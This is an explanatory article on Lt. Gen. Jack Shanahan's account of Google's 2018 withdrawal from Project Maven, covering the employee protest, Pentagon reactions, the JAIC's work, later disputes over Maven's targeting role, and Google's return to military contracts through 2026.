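# Jack Shanahan on Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

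## Who is Jack Shanahan, and why did Google leave Project Maven?

Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general. He was the first director of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence work, starting with the video from its drones. Google, one of Maven's contractors, told its staff in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, after thousands of employees had protested. Shanahan was still in charge of Maven at the time. In November 2019, he called the episode "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine".

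Shanahan came to artificial intelligence late in his career, after flying in fighter aircraft and working in intelligence. His official biography, the U.S. Air Force's *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*, lists a chemistry degree from the University of Michigan, a commission in 1984 and more than 2,800 flying hours as a navigator, many of them in the F-4 and F-15E. From 2003 he held several intelligence and command posts, and in August 2015 he became the Pentagon's Director for Defense Intelligence (Warfighter Support), the job that led him to Project Maven. In December 2018 he became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office the Pentagon had created that June to spread AI across the military. He retired in 2020, after 36 years in uniform.

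Shanahan was the senior officer who answered for Maven and often spoke for it in public, while Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps colonel with the title of chief, ran it day to day. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded the programme in a memo of 26 April 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). He made whoever held Shanahan's post the programme's director and had the team report directly to himself. Gregory Allen (2017), an analyst who followed the programme closely in its first year, described Maven as "directed by" Shanahan and "led by" Cukor. The team had six members at the start and about a dozen by the autumn. Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her 2026 book, credits Cukor with recruiting the big technology companies.

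### What Maven was for

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015) described analysts at an airbase in Florida who watched a live feed in 12-hour shifts and had to find a colleague to take over before they could go to the bathroom. AIwire's *Algorithms at War* (2017) reported that Shanahan spoke of analysts "staring at screens" for 6 to 11 hours at a time and compared their work to that of photographic interpreters in the Second World War.

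Much of the work was counting. Allen wrote that analysts tallied cars, people or activities on the screen and typed the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide. A team working around the clock could review only a fraction of what one drone recorded, and nobody ever looked at most of the rest. Shanahan told a conference in June 2017 that hiring another 1,000 analysts was "neither realistic nor feasible" on the budget at the time, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

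Work's memo therefore limited the team's first task to applying computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images or video, to drone footage from the campaign against the Islamic State. People first labelled stored footage by hand, completing more than 150,000 images by December 2017. Developers then trained neural networks on those examples until the software could pick out similar objects in new footage. The software drew a box around each object on the analyst's screen and displayed a confidence score. The first list of objects to detect had 38 classes. Cukor said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

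Was this a weapons project? Cukor told the same audience that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon", but he also said that people and computers together would improve the ability of "weapon systems to detect objects". Both statements were on the public record in July 2017, before Google had signed anything, and the dispute inside the company the next spring was in large part over which of them to take as the better description. (Maven did later grow into a targeting system.)

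The Pentagon could not build such software alone as fast as Work wanted, so the team went to industry. Google signed in September 2017, five months after the memo. The Intercept reported that the company had tried to conceal the deal behind a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal. Google already had a link to the Pentagon through Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet. Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body whose members helped advise on Maven.

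Shanahan came close to disclosing the arrangement himself. In an interview of 16 November 2017 with Over the Horizon, a military journal, he said that four small companies were writing algorithms for ordinary drone video, and that one of the best-known "internet data companies" was working on something harder. The harder work was on wide-area motion imagery, which comes from a sensor on the MQ-9 Reaper drone and shows a scene too large for analysts to watch in full. He did not name the company, but it was very probably Google, because the employees who protested a few months later said their employer's work for Maven involved the same kind of imagery. Shanahan said the programme "really" needed this company's engineers, which was much more than Google would soon say about its own role.

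### The protest

Word of the contract spread inside Google in late February 2018. The contract became public on 6 March, when the technology site Gizmodo published Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google's spokesperson described a pilot project in which the company was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for a person to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

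Many employees found that description inadequate. Their letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, opened with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018) reproduced their two demands, that Google cancel Maven and that it adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

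The signatories objected partly on moral grounds and partly out of concern for Google's own interests. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* quotes their warning that Maven would do lasting damage to Google's brand and its ability to hire, when it was "already struggling to keep the public's trust". They also argued that Google could not hand the moral responsibility for its technology to third parties. This was aimed at Google's main defence, that the software only flags images and somebody in the Air Force decides what to do about them. That matters much less if Google is responsible for what a customer does with its software.

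Press counts of the letter's signatures differ, mostly because the number kept rising. The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* reported more than 3,100 in early April. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) reported nearly 4,000 in mid-May, and Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported over 4,000 at the start of June. The outlier is the socialist magazine Jacobin (2018), which reported nearly 5,000 signatures and "dozens" of resignations a few days later. The safer figures are more than 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations. Gizmodo, Bloomberg and The Intercept roughly agree on the number of resignations.

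Some of the employees who resigned had reasons besides drones. Some told Gizmodo that people, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, and some that Google should do no military work at all. Others complained that executives had become less open about contentious decisions and less willing to listen, and a few cited unrelated grievances, such as the company's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. More than 700 academics signed their own letter against the contract. The campaign had less success outside Google. A petition asking Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to refuse Maven work as well had about 300 signatures by late July, according to C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018).

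Google's management defended the contract at first. Diane Greene ran the company's cloud business and was trying to win government customers from Amazon and Microsoft. She defended Maven at a staff meeting soon after the news broke, and later hosted debates with speakers on both sides. Fortune (2018), citing the news site Defense One, reported that in April Greene told a staff meeting she was sorry the company had signed the contract without ethical guidelines, and promised that Google would take on no more work of this kind until it had them.

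On Friday 1 June 2018, Greene told a weekly meeting of the cloud division that "there will be no follow-on to Maven," according to Bloomberg. Three people told Gizmodo that she said the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that Google had decided to pursue Maven when it was chasing military work more aggressively. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) excerpted Gizmodo's report. On this evidence, Google left because the protest had made the contract too damaging to keep. There is no sign that its leadership had come to think the work itself was wrong, and Greene was still defending its purpose in public a week later. Google was also giving up substantial expected revenue. Executives had played the contract down to staff as worth $9 million, but according to The Intercept the company expected the work to grow to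 $250 million a year.

### What Google promised, and what it did not

The company published its AI Principles on 7 June. It said it would not pursue weapons or anything else built or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". But it said it would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google kept the weapons pledge until February 2025, when it removed the wording as it moved back towards military work (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

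The principles might not have barred Maven. Software that puts boxes around trucks does not have injury as its principal purpose, though whether it would "directly facilitate" injury is debatable. C4ISRNET read the text as firmly ruling out only AI built specifically for weapons, with the other prohibitions open to interpretation. On that reading, the same image-processing software might be acceptable in the fight against the Islamic State over Iraq but prohibited in support of targeted killing over Afghanistan.

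Google left Maven under a separate commitment, which Greene (2018) put in writing the same day in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*. Google Cloud would finish the work under its existing contract and then seek no follow-on contracts for Maven. Greene refused the employees' first demand, that Google cancel the contract, because Google Cloud "honors its contracts". Google only partly met their second demand, for a promise never to build warfare technology, by making the narrower pledge on weapons. It did not rule out the military as a customer, and Greene's division was then pursuing a far larger Pentagon deal, the multibillion-dollar cloud contract known as JEDI.

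Reports also differ on when the work was to stop. The Associated Press (2018), summarising other outlets on the day of the announcement, said the contract would run until the end of 2019, but this looks like a mistake. Bloomberg quotes Greene as saying that the contract ran for 18 months and ended in March 2019, which fits a September 2017 start. Harwell (2018), in *Google to drop Pentagon AI contract after employee objections*, gives the same month from his own source. Google thus kept working on Maven for about nine months after saying it was leaving, and Shanahan was still the programme's director for most of that time.

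Even then, Google's break with Maven was not quite complete. Around 1 March 2019, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, confirmed in an email obtained by The Intercept that Google was not renewing its image-recognition contract. But he wrote that another technology company was taking over the work and would use "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform" to support some of it. He specified that this meant basic computing, not Google's AI services, and said that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. Renting out servers is a much smaller contribution than writing the algorithms, and the promises of June 2018 did not rule it out. Walker did not name the new contractor or say which parts of Maven would run on Google's machines or what Google would earn from them.

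## What did Shanahan say about the withdrawal, and what did he do about it?

Many people at the Pentagon took Google's decision badly. Five people who knew about the internal discussions told the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, of frustration, distress and even anger. On 28 June 2018 about 50 defence officials received an internal memo on the subject. "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," its author wrote. The worry was that the military would alienate the AI experts it needed and then fall behind its adversaries. Money was a smaller problem. Maven had cost about $70 million in 2017, and more than a dozen large defence firms soon offered to take over Google's work.

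At a conference in Washington on 26 June, Robert Work, who had founded Maven and since left office, said Google's employees had created "an enormous moral hazard for themselves", according to Engadget. He used the term loosely to mean that refusing to help can cost lives too. He conceded that the software "might wind up with us taking a shot", but said it might also save 500 Americans, or 500 allies or innocent civilians. C4ISRNET's *Why Google's Project Maven pullout is a moral hazard* (2018) reported his other complaint, that he had heard no Google employee object to the company's planned AI centre in China. Work said anything developed there would end up with the Chinese military.

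Officials whose job was to court technology companies were milder. Captain Sean Heritage, acting head of the Pentagon's Silicon Valley investment office, told the same conference that the disagreements were "small in number". Joshua Marcuse, executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, said that people with objections should work with the government on ethics and safety.

General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took up the complaint about China. In November 2018 he said he had "a hard time with companies" that share intellectual property in China and then "don't want to work for the US military". On 14 March 2019 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that such work was "more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military" than an indirect one. Google replied that it was working with the Pentagon, not the Chinese military. IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon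 Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* quoted Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, who thought the risk was real but knew of no definitive public evidence that Google's activities had directly helped the Chinese military.

Patrick Shanahan, then acting secretary of defense, made a harsher remark at that hearing, about Google's "lack of willingness to support DOD programs". He is easy to confuse with Jack Shanahan because Patrick had ordered the creation of the JAIC, which Jack then ran, and Jack had testified to a subcommittee of the same Senate committee two days before.

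### What he said before November 2019

Jack Shanahan seems to have said very little in public about Google during 2018. The military journal OTH interviewed him in November 2017 but didn't publish *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018) until 2 April, about a month after Gizmodo had named Google. The published interview still left the internet company he mentioned unnamed.

In July 2018, weeks after Google's announcement, Shanahan gave the keynote speech at an industry forum on algorithmic warfare. He discussed Maven and said the hardest part was getting AI to work in "systems that were never intended to use AI". He proposed commercial cloud services as part of the answer. He also complained that people who talk about AI go straight to the extremes, either machines that take over the world or robots that do whatever we wish. The account of the speech in GovConWire's *Potomac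 Officers Club Hosts Algorithmic Warfare Forum* (2018) does not mention Google.

He returned to that complaint while running the JAIC. On 27 March 2019, the day Dunford met Google's chief executive to discuss China, Shanahan told another industry conference that there were "grave misperceptions" about the Pentagon's work. He said some people imagined a "free-will agent" in a basement laboratory, waiting to roam the battlefield. Nextgov's *DOD AI chief* (2019) reported that he thought the conversation with parts of industry had gone "off-track", largely because of what people assumed the Pentagon was doing. He thought more transparency would help repair it.

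In February 2019, Shanahan told reporters that companies were enthusiastic about working with the Pentagon, "with very few exceptions". FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* also quoted his superior Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who saw no evidence that the department was missing out when a company declined. But in Defense Daily's *Pentagon To Be More Transparent With AI Program Objectives, JAIC Director Says*, Shanahan said the Pentagon could not reach its AI goals without the biggest companies.

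### The panel with Google

Shanahan gave his fullest account of the withdrawal on 5 November 2019, at a Washington conference held by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The commission, set up by Congress, had published its interim report the day before. He shared the stage with Kent Walker of Google and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who chaired both the commission and the Defense Innovation Board. The official video, DVIDS's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Speaks at AI Public Conference* (2019), runs 38 and a half minutes, and several reporters covered the event.

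Schmidt said he wanted to "put to bed this notion" that Silicon Valley would not work with the military, and Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* called the session an "unlikely lovefest". No one on the stage had signed the employees' letter, and both Shanahan and Walker had good reason to play down the quarrel because Google was by then working with the JAIC.

Shanahan called the work with Google "a very successful collaboration". The company had stayed to the end of its contract and delivered products that pleased his team. He said he had had "tremendous support" from Google, from its most senior leaders down to the engineers. He sympathised with the engineers, some of whom "almost felt a little bit ostracized" because colleagues criticised them for working with the Pentagon.

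Shanahan described the failure as one of explanation. "We lost the narrative very quickly," he said. FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven was a 'little bit of a canary'* reports that he complained of "wild stories" about Maven and said that anyone who searched for the project online would now find the word "controversial" permanently in front of its name. He said it had not been controversial to him or his team, or to anybody now "beyond some people who just don't like what we're doing". But the whole controversy came from people who disliked what Maven was doing.

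Shanahan's one real criticism of Google was that it was at first reluctant to discuss its role in Maven. Breaking Defense, paraphrasing him, reported that this reluctance led the public to misunderstand the project, and that the government had been willing to talk. In FedScoop's account, the blame is more evenly shared, because the Pentagon and Google had both neglected how the project looked from outside. The two accounts are compatible, since he could have thought that both sides explained too little and that Google was slower to start.

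He also insisted that Maven "is not a weapons project" and described it as computer vision for finding objects in video from unarmed drones. Breaking Defense's reporter added in brackets that the same analysis could find targets for other forces to strike.

Shanahan made headlines by saying that the episode was "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine". Miners once took canaries underground because carbon monoxide overcomes a small bird before it overcomes a person, which gave them time to get out. Shanahan was treating the clash as an early symptom of existing trouble between the Pentagon and the technology industry. He was not calling Google a danger to the country, as Dunford nearly had. If Google had not been the company involved, he said, "it would have happened to somebody else at some point". He thought the biggest lesson might be the need for transparency and a willingness on each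 side to say what it was trying to achieve.

He was also glad of the timing. He thought it was better for the break to come when it did than "on the verge of a conflict or a crisis", when the Pentagon would be asking for help. "We've gotten some of that out of the way," he said. This doesn't fit the canary metaphor well, because a canary's collapse warns of a danger that is still present, whereas Shanahan sounded as if he expected the early break to make later trouble less likely. But he said only "some of that" was out of the way, and he went on to describe problems that nobody had fixed.

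His list of those problems went beyond Maven and began with "Snowden, Apple encryption". Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents in 2013 that exposed the agency's collection of data from American internet companies. "Apple encryption" presumably refers to Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI break into a locked iPhone. Shanahan also listed the two sides' different working speeds and business models, and a "general mistrust" between them. "We started talking past each other instead of with each other," he said.

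Several of these causes have little to do with transparency. A more candid public account of Maven in 2017 might have calmed some of Google's employees, but it would not have made the Pentagon buy software any faster. Shanahan knew this and blamed the Pentagon. He said the military was playing "perpetual catch-up" with industry. Defense Daily quoted him as saying of the tech workers who did want to work with the Pentagon that "we don't make it easy for them". He believed there were far more of these workers than people sometimes suggested, but he acknowledged that others saw "no compelling reason" to work with it at all.

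Shanahan wanted the relationship repaired because, he told the audience, events in a future fight might play out in microseconds, and it would have to be "algorithm against algorithm". VentureBeat reported his view that the United States would run an "unacceptably high risk of losing" if only the other side had the machines. He concluded that government needed an "equal partnership" with industry and universities, and he hoped that even people suspicious of the government would see how much the country depended on AI.

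Walker had come to "set the record straight" for Google. He said it had been frustrating to hear people doubt the company's commitment to national defence. On Maven, Google had decided "to press the reset button" until it had its own AI principles and a process for reviewing projects. He said this was a decision about "a discrete contract" and did not show how willing Google was to work with the military. He listed what the company was doing for the JAIC, from cybersecurity to healthcare, and for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, including work against deepfakes. "We're eager to do more," he said. Google would still not build weapons, and he said it recognised "the limits of our experience" in that field. Walker also admitted that Google's employees did not all agree on such questions.

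"Reset" understates what happened. Google published its principles within a week of telling staff that it would leave Maven, and it did not return to the contract. But Walker was right that the company had never renounced military work in general.

### What he did at the JAIC

By the time of the panel, Shanahan had been running the JAIC for almost a year, and part of his job was to improve relations with industry. In February 2019 he told reporters that before a project began, his staff and the company would discuss what the company was building and how the Pentagon intended to use it. He said this had caused no real problems. The practice addressed one of the grievances at Google, where many employees had learned of the contract months after the company signed it.

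He told senators much the same on 12 March 2019. His written statement, printed in the hearing record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), listed "bonds of trust with AI leaders in industry and academia" among the ingredients for the JAIC's success. Like Dunford, he was worried about China, but he drew a different conclusion. He said Chinese venture capital would fund the best American companies if the Pentagon was "not giving them an opportunity", and he did not want that to happen. He proposed telling firms of every size more clearly that the military wanted their business.

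At a briefing on 30 August, Shanahan said there was a "real risk of not moving as fast as China" in AI unless the government found a way to strengthen its bonds with industry and academia, Business Insider reported.

The JAIC's first two projects had little to do with drone strikes. One used AI to predict mechanical faults in H-60 helicopters. The other was for disaster relief, and included software to trace the edges of wildfires from aerial images. The Center for Public Integrity saw a public relations motive in the second choice and called it "politically shrewd". It had described disaster relief as the JAIC's first major initiative when Shanahan was still only "set to" take over, so the idea was probably not his alone. But he embraced it, telling the Senate it was an "inspiring, societally-beneficial, life-saving mission" that would bring companies and universities into a new kind of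 joint effort with the Pentagon.

There was also a technical reason for the disaster project. Deasy pointed out that it involved using AI to search video and still images of very large areas, and that much of the resulting software would be useful elsewhere in the department. Shanahan said in his statement that the JAIC was reusing tools and lessons from Maven for wildfires and hurricanes. An engineer who refused to work on Maven might therefore have been happy to work on very similar software for disaster response.

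Shanahan said openly that military operations would come next. In the March hearing he mentioned a project for 2020 aimed at "peer competitors", the Pentagon's phrase for rivals such as China and Russia. By August he was saying that the largest effort of the coming year would be on manoeuvre and fires, meaning the movement of forces and the use of weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon AI Leader Optimistic About More Money, New Projects in 2020* listed faster targeting decisions among that effort's aims. He was careful not to oversell the work. When the head of Air Combat Command compared Maven's software to a three-year-old that was still learning, Shanahan told reporters that this was exactly what he would have expected, according to Breaking Defense.

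The Pentagon had also responded to Google's departure by asking the Defense Innovation Board to draft ethical principles for military AI. Marcuse managed the review and said he was seeking out critics. The review took 15 months and included public hearings, and the board published five principles the week before the NSCAI panel. Shanahan had the JAIC work closely with the board. On the panel, he and Walker agreed that the principles were a good starting point for cooperation. Shanahan added that China and Russia had held no such process and that he expected they never would.

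His support had limits. He said in February 2019 that the review "doesn't stop us from going forward". In written answers to the Senate, he promised to work with allies on international norms for AI, "while precluding unnecessary restrictions" on what the Pentagon could develop and field. In January 2020, after meetings in Brussels, he said he worried that some European countries might become "immobilized by debates" over regulation and ethics. He seems to have wanted principles that the military could follow without slowing down.

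Liz O'Sullivan had quit Clarifai, another of Maven's contractors, in protest at its work on the project. She told VentureBeat that neither the board nor the commission had given opponents of autonomous weapons enough of a voice. "They stacked the deck," she said. She wanted the technology industry to keep working with the government, on the condition that engineers understood what their work was for and consented to it. Shanahan said he offered companies something close to this. But she pointed out that some of the work is classified, so engineers cannot always know its purpose. Shanahan's lesson about transparency does not cover this problem, and a company's managers may in any case know things that its engineers do not.

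On his last day at the JAIC, in late May 2020, Shanahan said the centre was ready to turn to warfighting. FedScoop's *Military's AI hub is ready to think about war* reported that the early work would include faster communications, not "killer robots", but that the plans extended to coordinating weapons fire. Some of the JAIC's products would go into the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Shanahan said a team was putting the ethical principles into practice, and that testing at the JAIC should become a "gold standard". He also said the military could not "let up on the gas pedal one bit". Earlier that month the JAIC had awarded an $800 million order for the warfighting work to Booz Allen Hamilton, an established government contractor, which was to bring in smaller companies as subcontractors.

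## Does the record bear out his account?

Shanahan blamed silence, particularly Google's, for the break with the company. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019) reports his sharpest version of this. He said on a panel that the company "made a strategic decision" not to talk about what it was doing, and that it had not been fully open with its own employees.

### Who kept Google's role quiet

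Google's internal emails largely support him. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) published parts of an exchange about whether to announce the deal, written in September 2017, the month Google joined Maven. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, called it "red meat to the media" and feared stories that Google was secretly building AI weapons. According to Business Insider, she told a colleague in defence sales to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI".

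Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, explained in the same exchange why the Pentagon would stay quiet too. The contract ran through ECS Federal, and its terms barred press releases without "our mutual consent". The Defense Department, she wrote, "will not say anything about Google without our approval". That would explain why Shanahan did not name the internet company in his interview two months later.

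Black also thought the secret would not last. Google's involvement "will eventually get out", she warned, and she asked whether it would not be best to release the news "on our terms". Google announced nothing, and Gizmodo broke the story six months later. So someone inside the company had argued for disclosure two years before Shanahan called transparency the main lesson. (Black was no campaigner for openness. In another email that month, quoted by The Intercept (2019), she worried about freedom-of-information requests and wrote of "the need to keep Google under the radar".)

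The record gives less support to Shanahan's claim that the government was willing to talk. In March 2018 a reporter for The Intercept asked the Pentagon for documents on Maven's use of Google technology. Officials found 5,000 pages and released none. Lisa Hershman, the department's acting chief management officer, defended the refusal in a memo that December. She classed the material as "critical infrastructure security information", which the law defines largely in terms of physical things such as pipelines and stores of explosives. She accepted that the public would gain something from release, but argued that even single facts about Maven could help an adversary and endanger lives. Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that all 5,000 pages were unfit to publish.

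Google's role as a contractor had been public for nine months by then, so the refusal cannot have been meant to keep it secret for the company's sake. The withholding of information also continued after Google's contract ended. Poulson, in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, reported that the department had deleted the public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million Maven contract with ECS Federal.

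The Pentagon was willing to describe Maven in general terms, as it had in July 2017, but not to release details, while Google wanted nobody to know it was involved. C4ISRNET's June 2018 editorial *Clash of cultures?* guessed that Google had probably just followed the Pentagon's custom of not discussing such work. The emails suggest otherwise, because Li was worried about Google's image.

Google kept quiet about Maven, but its own engineers still found out. Laura Nolan, who later resigned over the project, told the Internet Health Report (2022) that she first heard of it in late 2017, in a private chat with another technical lead.

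Brendan McCord helped manage Google's part of Maven from the Pentagon's side and later wrote the department's AI strategy. When asked on the podcast Eye on AI in 2019 about the public relations battle over Maven, he did not bring up secrecy. He thought people would have responded to an appeal to their values, and that the government hadn't "done quite a good enough job in inspiring them". Like Shanahan, he assumed that Maven had a good case and that officials had failed to make it.

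### "Not a weapons project"

A better explanation would have helped only if the critics had misunderstood Maven, as Shanahan was sure they had. Manson gives the strongest evidence that they had not. She reports that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that even at the beginning the team was trying to put AI on drones "or maybe even missiles", and that the campaigners' concerns were "well-founded". Robert Work told her that he had always seen AI as a route to autonomy. He described two kinds: "autonomy at rest", a system that finds targets and pairs them with weapons, and "autonomy on the move", robots and drones that cross the front line first.

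The founders kept this to themselves. Manson told The Wire China that for several years nobody used the word "targeting" even in internal discussions. She said part of the reason was bureaucratic, because Maven had started as an intelligence effort, targeting belonged to operations, and its backers did not want it to fail before it got going.

In these interviews Manson attributes the aim to Cukor and Work, and does not say whether Shanahan shared it. Shanahan may well have believed what he said on the panel, but he had large ambitions for AI himself. In October 2017 he visited a Google lab and met 50 people from the Maven team. According to an internal Google timeline obtained by The Intercept, he said that nothing in the department should ever go into service again "without a built-in AI capability", which leaves no exception for weapons.

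The best defence of Shanahan is that Google's labelling software was limited in what it did. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the algorithms "did not select the targets or order strikes". Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, said in an interview excerpted by CNAS (2018) that drones spend most of their time "just watching", and that the military values them mainly for this.

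The early software also worked too poorly to guide much. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that when it was first deployed, in Somalia in 2017, special operators found it useless and disconnected it. One problem, Manson told Hendrix, was that the software judged each frame of video separately, so its detections flickered on and off. The operators changed their minds after someone from Maven worked alongside them, but more than half of the detections were still wrong.

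Even so, Maven's surveillance work was closely tied to combat. In one of its first successes, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes during a live American raid after analysts had missed them. The Pentagon's point is that a human still had to decide what to do about that person. But the software was directly helping troops in the raid, as well as sparing analysts tedious work.

Cukor, Maven's chief, also wanted more from Google than labels. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, discusses his plan for "a kind of Google Earth for war", a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. He hoped Google would build this map, but the company left before it had done so. Shanahan's description therefore fits what Google delivered much better than what Cukor wanted.

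Shanahan was also describing Maven as it stood in November 2019. By then Palantir had been working on Cukor's map for about a year. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the result, the Maven Smart System, for targeting. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps when it used the system to help Ukraine, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system and told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated."

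In 2026 the United States used the system in its war with Iran. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave Manson similar capacity figures of under 100 targets a day without computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once language models were added. Manson told Hendrix that the pace of the Iran strikes need not be due to AI. Central Command has said that it uses AI tools but has not named them, though Manson's reporting identified Maven as one.

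People still make the final decision to strike, but they do less of the work before it. When Manson studied the system in 2023 and 2024, humans were involved at six points in its decision cycle. Computers were taking over at three, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. An officer described approving the software's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

None of this establishes what Maven was in 2018, because a tool for labelling video can become a targeting tool without anyone planning it. The case against Shanahan depends on Manson's reporting on what the founders intended. If she is right, the employees who signed the letter understood the programme more accurately than its director described it to the public.

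### Whether openness would have helped

If the Pentagon had been fully open with Google's engineers in 2017, it would have had to tell them about targeting. That seems unlikely to have reassured people who did not want Google in the business of war at all. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes their view that the contract stood "in direct opposition to our core values". Because they objected to the purpose of the work, a franker account of that purpose would have strengthened their argument.

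Shanahan's remedy suits a different group, the engineers who resented finding out late or who might have accepted surveillance work with firm limits. Some who resigned did complain that executives weren't open enough. But the letter's 4,000 signatories all signed the same text, so their signatures can't show how many would have been persuaded by more candour.

Anthropic's experience is some evidence for his view. Manson said in the interview with Bateman that the company did not hide its classified military work from its staff and gave them an explicit moral case for it. Its fight with the Pentagon in 2026 was over limits its management had set, whereas Google's managers in 2018 defended the contract against their own employees. The comparison is loose, since people who object to military work may not join such a company.

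### Who replaced Google

If the withdrawal was a canary, other companies should have run into the same trouble. Maven itself had little difficulty finding replacements. Amazon and Microsoft supplied algorithms, and even Google's own stayed in use. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and the Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them. Manson identifies that company as Xnor.ai, a small startup, which may be the firm that Kent Walker left unnamed in his email of March 2019. In early 2020, Apple bought Xnor.ai and stopped its work for Maven, the closest parallel here to Google's withdrawal.

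Palantir, a data-analysis company with roots in intelligence work, gained the most. Cukor had first wanted DeepMind, Google's best-known AI laboratory, then Google Brain, another of its research groups, and had settled for Google Cloud because it was looking for customers. After Google decided not to renew, he called Palantir, whose software he had used in Afghanistan, and asked it to build his map. Palantir was reluctant because it wanted to analyse the data rather than design an attractive interface for it. But its business with the Pentagon seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the programme "brought Palantir back to life".

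The Maven Smart System proved useful in Ukraine. From 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used it to find possible targets and pass their locations to Ukrainian forces. On the busiest day, the corps passed on 267 locations. Every American combatant command now uses the system, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025.

One member of the Maven team believes Google's departure led to the deaths of ten civilians in an American drone strike during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul. He wrote on LinkedIn that they "would have been alive" if Maven's effort to put AI on drone video had not suffered delays, which he blamed on Google's resistance. The strike took place without Maven's help, three years after Google's announcement. This is the most serious charge against the protesters, but nobody can test it, because better software might have recognised the civilians or might have made the same mistake as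 the people watching.

A Google engineer who had opposed the contract was unimpressed by this kind of argument. People "always say it will save lives", she told Manson, but "don't really specify how". Kraus answers that software can detect civilians a person would miss. But he thinks the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, because commanders who can find targets more efficiently may order more strikes.

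### Google's return and the protest that failed

Google returned to military work in stages. It dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025 and won a Pentagon contract that July. In April 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

Beatrice Nolan reported that the contract says Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told her that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to respect either limit. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on surveillance, but cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its text.

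This deal went well beyond Maven. In 2018 Google could point to a single product with a stated use, which it cannot do for a general-purpose model on a secret network. Nearly 600 employees signed an open letter when news of the negotiations leaked, and the total later reached about 1,000. They asked Google to refuse all classified work because, as The Next Web quotes them, harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, about 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

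Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, gave Fortune reasons why this protest was weaker. Layoffs across the industry had made workers easier to ignore, and companies hoped AI might replace some of them. Google had also shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. "It is harder to organize internally now," she said.

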